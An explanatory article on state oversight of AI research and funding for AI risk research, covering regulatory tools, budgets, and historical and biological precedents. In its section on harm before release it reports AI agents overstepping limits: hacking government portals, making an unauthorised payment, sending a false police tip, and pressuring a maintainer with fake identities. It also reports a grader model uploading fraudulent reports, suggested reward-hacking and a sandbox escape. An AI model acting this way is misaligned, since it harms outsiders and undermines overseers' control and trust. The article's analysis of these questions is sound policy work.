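# Government oversight of AI research and who should pay for research on AI risk

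## What is being regulated and what is being funded

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) research and fund some of it themselves. Most public argument about AI concerns products already on sale, such as chatbots. A narrower argument concerns whether the state should oversee the research behind those products at all, and whether public bodies, the companies that build AI, or private donors should pay for research on AI risk. AI risk research aims to make AI systems safe, controllable or better understood, and it includes testing models for dangerous abilities.

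Regulation and funding are linked in practice because states have long steered science through grants, and whoever pays a laboratory can set terms. This influence is weak where research is privately funded, as most work on the most capable AI is. Some people who doubt that anyone can write good rules for AI in time would rather have the state spend money on safety.

AI risk research is usually contrasted with capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able, but the two overlap in practice. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and easier to sell, so its cost could reasonably be counted as spending on either kind of research.

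### From idea to release

An AI system goes through research, development and internal use before its public release. In research, someone tries out an idea about how machines might learn, usually on a small scale. For example, a graduate student might test a new way for a language model to check its own arithmetic. In development, a company builds a particular system, mostly by training it, which means running vast amounts of text or other data through the model on thousands of chips, often for months. Internal use begins when staff start using the model for the company's own work, such as writing software, while customers still have no access. At public release, the company opens the model to customers or posts it for anyone to download.

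These stages overlap. A model in internal use may already be helping with research on its successor, so a company can get much of a system's benefit, and run much of its risk, without ever releasing it. Oversight of research means state powers that apply before release, while a company designs, trains, tests or uses a system internally.

A law on released products can miss how a company builds, uses and guards a model it hasn't released. For example, a statute might forbid offering the public a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent. If a company trained a model, discovered that it could do this, and kept it for its own staff, the company would break no rule because it had offered the public nothing. Even if a thief copied the model the next week, the statute would not cover how the company had built or guarded it.

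A British minister told the House of Commons that a series of regulations apply to AI "at the point of use", along with some voluntary requirements, according to *Artificial Intelligence* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and does and funds AI risk research, had analysed models before release, and that this had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before they came out. Early access does not in itself give AISI the power to stop a release.

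### What a state can do

The lightest tool is a condition on a grant. An agency that pays for a project can require a safety review or open publication, and a laboratory that dislikes the terms can turn down the money. Disclosure rules go further by requiring a company to give officials or the public information, such as the results of its safety tests, without limiting what it may build. Inspection powers let officials check a company's claims themselves by visiting its premises, reading its records or testing the model.

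Under a licensing system, people need the state's permission to carry out an activity, and the state can withdraw that permission. Licensing every student project would be absurd, so AI proposals often apply a legal duty only above a compute threshold. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. Under approval before release, a regulator must clear the finished product before it reaches the public, as with medicines. Some current bills would require this for AI. A ban is the strictest tool because neither care nor paperwork can make the activity legal.

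The ordering is rough, since a harsh licensing system can be more burdensome than a lenient approval system. The choice of tool is also separate from the choice of stage. A government could ban the release of some kind of model but leave research on it free, or it could require only disclosure, starting from the first day of training. Being "for regulating AI" can therefore mean supporting very different policies.

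Licences and approvals impose requirements that a company must meet before it begins. Under liability, a company needs no permission to begin, but a court makes it pay if it causes harm. Officials therefore don't have to foresee what will go wrong. However, liability relies on a victim being able to prove the cause and on the company having enough money left to pay.

### Who pays, who chooses, who works, who sees

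The question of who funds AI risk research includes four smaller ones: who pays, who decides what to study, who does the work, and who sees the results. When a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) runs a safety team in-house, it pays the salaries, sets the agenda, runs the experiments, and decides whether outsiders see the results.

Other arrangements split the roles. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions. AISI, a government body, created the fund, and a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reports. Researchers outside OpenAI do the work. "Industry-funded" and "government research"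 would each describe only part of this arrangement. Who sees the findings depends on the terms of a grant, not its size. A funder can insist on open publication, or it can ask to read the results first and hold some back.

Donors also divide the roles in different ways. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of private funders, the largest of them, Coefficient Giving, finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications, so its staff largely choose what to support. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy people on where to give. On Manifund, an open grant platform, "regrantors" decide independently how to give away money that others provide.

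Funders can also contribute in forms other than cash. Britain is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so most of its work is probably not strictly AI risk research. The companies control and price the product they are contributing, so the value of the credits is hard to compare with that of the public money.

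### Why the market might pay too little

Economists call something a public good if it is hard to stop people from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A flood barrier is a public good because it protects the whole town, including the households that refused to pay. A published method for detecting hidden dangerous abilities in AI models is also a public good, since every developer can use it and it does not wear out. But the company that paid for the work gets only part of the benefit, and its rivals have a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

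A spillover is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and pay for it. The published method has a beneficial spillover. An example of a harmful spillover is a badly tested model helping a stranger break into a hospital's computers. Unless a court or a regulator intervenes, the developer doesn't pay for that harm.

Companies have commercial reasons to fund some AI risk research. Work that stops a chatbot from inventing facts pleases paying customers, and a company can gain an advantage over competitors by keeping a safety technique secret. Private funding is most likely to fall short for work that everyone can use and no customer asks for.

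### What each side spends

Published budgets give the firmest figures for governments. Britain's science and technology ministry sets out AISI's budget to the end of the decade (DSIT, 2025). The nearest US equivalent to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside the Commerce Department. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's current and requested funding. For donors, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives that organisation's own totals, and the figures for other donors are the *Bulletin*'s estimates. The totals for all donors below are sums of the *Bulletin*'s entries.

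| Who pays | Amount | Period | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | £66m | 2025/26 | AISI's whole planned budget | DSIT |
| UK government | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | The same, to maintain current operations | DSIT |
| US government | $11.0m | 2026 | CAISI as a whole | Gates and Szakal |
| US government | $28.0m | Fiscal 2027 | A request to Congress for CAISI | Gates and Szakal |
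| Coefficient Giving | $168m | 2024 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | 2025 | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn | 2026, expected | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| All listed donors | About $550m | 2025 | Grants, many of them best guesses | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| All listed donors | About $1.8bn | 2026, expected | The same | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

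The government rows are incomplete. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for AISI but didn't say how many years the money would cover, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure. Not all of CAISI's money goes to risk research. The request covers testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also the global adoption of American AI and the study of Chinese models.

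The figures in the donor rows are larger and less certain. "Fieldbuilding" includes work such as training and recruiting people, which may lead to research but isn't research itself. The *Bulletin* credits Coefficient with $400 million in 2025, but Coefficient counts $351 million, and using the lower figure would bring the total for all donors closer to $500 million. Some grants may appear twice, under the donor and again under the fund that passed the money on. The 2026 total also depends on a few speculative estimates. Longview's $350 million, for example, is double a half-year figure.

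Another $250 million of that total is a guess about the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation has promised at least $1 billion over a year, but according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), that sum is split among life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. AI resilience includes biosecurity as well as the safety of AI models, which the foundation says covers independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. Counting the full $1 billion as safety funding therefore overstates the amount several times over.

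Donors currently seem to provide much more money than governments. In the table, AISI and CAISI together have less than a third of what Coefficient alone committed in 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, says government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The analysis also counts other public bodies, including Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), but these would have to add hundreds of millions of dollars a year to close the gap, and DSIT puts ARIA's entire 2025/26 budget, for all subjects, at £184 million.

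Company spending on safety is the largest unknown. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated from staffing that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She called the investment something like a rounding error compared with the money for more powerful systems. But headcount is a poor guide to spending, because a small team can use a lot of compute and engineers with other job titles do some of the safety work. The companies may well outspend the governments in the table, but staffing figures aren't enough to determine whether they do.

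*How much is being invested globally in AI*, Best Practice AI's compilation of secondary sources, puts the largest technology companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at around $660 billion. The donors' expected $1.8 billion is a little over a quarter of one percent of that. Even if the true infrastructure figure were half as large, the share would still be well under one percent. The ratio gives a sense of scale but cannot show how much funding would be enough, because chips and data centres are expensive and many of them serve paying customers, while risk research pays largely for people. Public funding shows a similar imbalance. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), nearly 180 times the sum it requested for CAISI.

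### How the debate arose

In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) was worried about robotics (including intelligent machines), genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He argued that these technologies could copy themselves and that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them, whereas building a nuclear weapon had taken rare materials and closely guarded information. He considered defensive shields but judged that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats. The remaining option was relinquishment, which means giving up a line of research altogether, by choice or by law. Joy described it as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

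Joy's hopeful precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. As he told it, the US reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to duplicate, so inventing them would mostly arm others. He admitted that relinquishment would be hard to verify, especially where forbidden work looks like legitimate work. Nuclear technology had split fairly cleanly into military and commercial uses, unlike the technologies he wanted relinquished. He expected verification to require inspections on an unprecedented scale and to cause fights over privacy and trade secrets.

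The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He held that the developments were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Ten years later, the law professor John McGinnis wrote an essay opposing restrictions on AI research and favouring public funding for making AI safe.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought the argument to a much wider audience. At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium in October 2014, he said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Washington Examiner's *Space entrepreneur thinks artificial intelligence is ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) reports that he proposed national and international oversight of AI research. The longer quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* is vaguer. In it, he was "increasingly inclined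 to think" that there should be "some regulatory oversight", but he did not say which stage of AI development it should cover.

Three months later, in January 2015, leading AI researchers signed an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Galef (2015) confirms the date in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Musk. They recommended more research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, but did not ask for regulation or specify who should pay for the research. Within days, Musk announced $10 million for research grants that the institute would administer, according to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons.

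Elon Musk still supported regulation in July 2017, when he told a meeting of US state governors that government should oversee AI's development, as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*. He said regulation normally follows a run of disasters and a public outcry, and that this would be too late with AI, according to International Business Times' *Tesla's Elon Musk Warns US Governors* (2017).

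The Future of Life Institute has since moved towards supporting stricter regulation. In 2023 it joined a call for AI licensing. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement now has more than 130,000 signatures. Its position is much closer to Joy's than to that of the 2015 letter.

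## The case for state oversight of AI research

Supporters of oversight usually begin with spillovers. To illustrate, suppose a developer could spend six more months testing a model, which would cost it $1 billion in lost sales and cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by three percentage points. The tests are worth $3 billion to society. But if the company has only enough money to pay $10 billion in damages, they are worth only $0.3 billion to its shareholders, so it will skip them.

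Competition makes this worse, because much of the lost $1 billion goes to rivals that didn't wait. If every developer had to run the same tests, customers couldn't switch to a rival that skipped them, and each company might lose only $0.2 billion, less than the $0.3 billion it saves in expected damages. All would be better off under a common rule, but none has a reason to test first. A voluntary pact would be unstable because any member could win customers by quietly breaking it.

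Leading companies have said something similar about themselves. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Four days later OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). These statements fit the racing argument but are fairly weak evidence for it, because an executive loses little by proposing a slowdown that rivals will probably refuse.

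The last step in the argument is that some harms from AI could be irreversible. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, nobody can recall them the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car. Courts and parliaments mostly respond to damage after it happens, which works if the first accident is small enough to learn from. If one of the early disasters could be irreversible, Elon Musk was right in 2017 to object to waiting for disasters, and some rules have to come before them.

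Opponents reject different parts of this argument. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought the danger was too remote to justify rules, and compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), mainly dispute that the harms would be irreversible. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to notice harms and adapt. Advocates of liability accept that spillovers exist but think courts and insurers can make companies pay for them. Others doubt that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, since business customers also want products that don't embarrass them.

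The argument also assumes that officials can recognise the danger and write rules that do more good than harm, though its supporters often leave this unstated. Someone who doubts this can be very worried about AI and still reject state oversight. John McGinnis, for example, took the risk from AI seriously but doubted that restricting research could work.

### Harm before release

In 2026, AI systems repeatedly caused trouble before release, while companies were testing them or using them internally, so rules on released products are not enough.

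OpenAI set up a public page of such cases after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites and running software.) By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

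In one June case, which OpenAI rated critical, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September. In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

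The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested a cause for the Hugging Face hack. He thinks automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training runs, which made later cheating more likely. If he is right, the fault arose during training, and an official who checks only finished products would be too late to prevent it.

The best-documented case is Australian, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates:

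- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a retrospective search through billions of runs.
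- **10 September:** After another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff at the agency first saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the vulnerability was real.

The news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. It also reports possible compromises of three other government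 systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

A legal duty to report incidents promptly could have removed most of the 29 days. By itself, it would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach. No duty on companies would have shortened the last nine days, because that delay was the government's own.

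Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which staff found only in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

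In October, Anthropic reported further cases that it considers much less serious. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal. In July, a Claude model had used one of the forms to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false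 tip* (2026).

None of these cases seems to have done grave or lasting damage, so they do little to support the claim about irreversible harm. They are much better evidence that unreleased systems already affect outsiders, and that companies often discover these effects late and decide for themselves when to disclose them. Opponents of new government powers can fairly reply that the companies published most of these cases themselves and that laws against computer intrusion already exist.

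State testing carries the same risk. During a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, according to Anthropic's account as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A government that wants to inspect dangerous models will need to contain them at least as well as the companies do.

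### What outsiders can see

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing part of the research. The answer matters for oversight because regulators and safety researchers have less time to catch up if each model helps build the next one faster.

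The access was generous by the industry's standards. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and a private version of Anthropic's published August risk report. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

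Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

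METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. All of this concerns tasks with gradable answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators state that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more chips) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

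That reason is respectable, especially to anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast. It is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals, and so from the public, but it does not justify keeping it from a regulator bound to secrecy. Medicines regulators routinely read trade secrets they may not publish. A state with inspection powers could do the same here if it could guard the material and hire people able to interpret it, though neither is easy.

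Needing permission limited METR in other ways. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check, of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, would have begun to fill the largest gap in the figures on who pays for AI risk research. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions, a risk that an inspector with a legal right of entry would not face.

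The assessment also showed how much a company's public account can differ from its private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its private report gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

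On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. US law penalises misleading statements in such filings, so investors already have a legal right to candour that the public lacks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for allowing an investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena its full version.

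### Precedents from biology

States have overseen research before it produced anything for sale, most famously in biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to the risk.

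The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned that agreement into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their funding. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grant money after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. The guidelines were voluntary for private companies. Congress considered bills to make them binding on companies too, but did not pass any.

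The guidelines did not bind private companies, and this mattered almost at once. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England. Genentech, a private company, announced success that September. The rules only partly explain the different results, since Genentech built its gene chemically and so avoided the strictest containment anyway. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the guidelines to everyone in the city, including companies. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so binding rules clearly didn't drive the industry away.

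The feared microbes never appeared, and NIH began loosening the guidelines within a few years. Opponents of AI oversight can cite this as a scare that slowed good science. Supporters can answer that the delay was short and that officials relaxed the rules when the evidence came in. Both readings seem fair. But no companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on gene splicing in the 1970s, which made it much easier for everyone to pause and consider the risks.

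The second precedent concerns gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 news broke that two teams had altered bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding in October 2014 for such work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later granted exceptions for ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of funding proposals.

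The state again acted as a funder, so it could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop. In May 2025, more than ten years after the first pause, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. He also told officials to draw up a strategy for research done without federal money, which the government was still trying to control.

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, by contrast, applies to every laboratory in the country, whoever pays for the work. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, roughly when the first trace of a body axis forms. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. Researchers need a licence from a dedicated regulator, and no licence can permit work past the limit. Anyone who breaks the limit can face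 up to ten years in prison.

For about 25 years the limit barely restricted research, because nobody could keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. No federal statute imposed it on the New York team, which was following professional guidelines. The limit therefore held even after it began to restrict research, and even where the law that created it did not apply. Five years later the main international society of stem cell researchers relaxed its own guidelines, which suggests that such restraint weakens as the forbidden research becomes more attractive.

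Grant conditions modelled on the NIH guidelines would bind a university group that studies small models on public money, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which train frontier models with private money. British embryo law is a closer precedent because it also covers private laboratories. Its 14-day limit was unusually easy to enforce, however, because days are simple to count. A compute threshold is the nearest equivalent in AI, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and better methods keep lowering the amount needed for any given ability.

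### Disclosure, licensing or a ban

Supporters of oversight disagree about how much of it they want. Disclosure is the mildest demand, and people who agree on little else support it. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears catastrophe, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst sceptical of heavy regulation, proposed that companies reveal dangerous abilities while models are still in development, publish their safety arguments and protect whistleblowers. Nobody yet knows which detailed rules would help, and this information is useful whichever of them is right. Chan and Huamani reported that Amodei and Altman have both supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, though evaluators invited by a company can still face the limits that METR faced.

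Disclosure informs officials but may not let them act on what they learn, so supporters of licensing want the state to have the power to refuse permission. Altman himself asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license work above some level of capability and could revoke the licence. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can emerge without warning, and that it is hard to stop the misuse of a model that people already have or to keep it from spreading.

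A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its work is safe enough before starting. It also directly addresses the race between companies, because they all have to wait for the same approval. The cost falls hardest on small firms that cannot afford compliance staff, and a little suspicion is reasonable when the head of an established company asks for a licensing system.

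Supporters of a ban think licensing cannot ensure safety. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no one knows how to build a safe superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at nearly everything. If they are right, no applicant for a licence could show that its system was safe. Engineers also could not learn by trial and error if the first serious error killed everyone, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the work and monitor the chips it needs. The Future of Life Institute has called for a less strict prohibition, with conditions for lifting it.

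Supporters of licensing and supporters of a ban disagree largely about whether trustworthy safety tests exist or could exist soon. If inspectors could reliably tell a safe training run from a dangerous one, a ban would needlessly give up large benefits, but if they can't, a licence is little more than paperwork. A ban would also have to hold in every country that could build the banned systems, and inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work that looks the same, a problem Bill Joy raised in 2000.

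## The case against restricting AI research

John McGinnis thought inspectors could never solve that problem. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, rejected Joy's call for relinquishment in roughly five steps:

1. AI gives armies an advantage. US forces had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007.
2. No major state will therefore give up AI research on its own. If the United States did, rogue states would have even more reason to pursue it.
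3. That leaves a worldwide agreement, which needs verification. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard this was even for nuclear weapons.
4. Verification would be harder for AI. Building a bomb takes heavy infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas many routes may lead to advanced AI, and the research "can be done in a garage".
5. Restriction would therefore hold back the countries that obey it and end up "empowering the worst nations on earth".

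McGinnis doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the research was cheap and its products were profitable. Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to do dangerous research. McGinnis replied that many would refuse, that governments and private employers would tempt the others, and that even sincere scientists couldn't predict which discoveries would matter.

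The steps in McGinnis's argument concern bans, so they don't support his broader conclusion against heavy regulation. A duty to report a breach within a week gives a foreign rival almost no advantage. The last step also assumes that the world is safer if the United States leads. Officials in Beijing could make the same argument for China, which is a large part of why races are hard to stop.

### An earlier version from people worried about AI

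The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took the danger far more seriously than McGinnis but had reached a similar position nine years earlier. It wanted to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Its book-length plan, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign.

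Yudkowsky objected to regulation mostly because he doubted that regulators would know how to make AI safe. He expected lawmakers to demand whatever sounded safest, such as unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such commands would not work. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly system and let a court check compliance. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it might do harm by imposing its ideas on all the others.

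On relinquishment, he thought Joy's "we" assumed a unity that humanity did not have. Computing power would keep growing, which would put AI within reach of countries that ignored a ban, then of smaller factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". The ban would also drive projects into secrecy and stop academics from sharing ideas about safety. Selective support, which meant speeding up the work one favours, could start to help without a political majority. McGinnis broadly agreed, but wanted the government to provide some of the support through research grants.

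Yudkowsky has since changed his mind, as his 2025 book with Nate Soares shows. In September 2026 Soares told a Chinese newspaper that international monitoring of advanced AI chips might be easier than policing nuclear weapons, but that the opportunity would not last, according to *OpenAI与Anthropic前研究员离职警告* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Soares's view contradicts McGinnis's. Which of them is right depends mainly on how much compute the dangerous work needs.

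### The garage in 2026

The premise that people could do advanced AI research in a garage was reasonable in 2010. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, used two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom to train the image-recognition system that helped start the current AI boom.

Training a frontier model now takes far more computing power than an individual has. By 2025, the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 29,000 chips could finish in 100 days, while a person with one chip would need about 7,900 years.

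A cluster of that size draws about 40 megawatts, so the local power company knows about it, and satellites can photograph the building. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The US government already uses this dependence to limit which chips China can buy. After a summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

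Smugglers evade these controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper estimate would be enough for several runs of the size above, although the chips would still need a building and a power supply.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a bigger problem for enforcement. The best are only some months behind the leading closed models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. The Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) reports that it came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people working in a garage could not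 afford that hardware, but the "institutions no richer than colleges" that McGinnis had in mind could.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a model, during testing by AISI in August. A small group can now experiment on a model with that ability without a chip inspector noticing.

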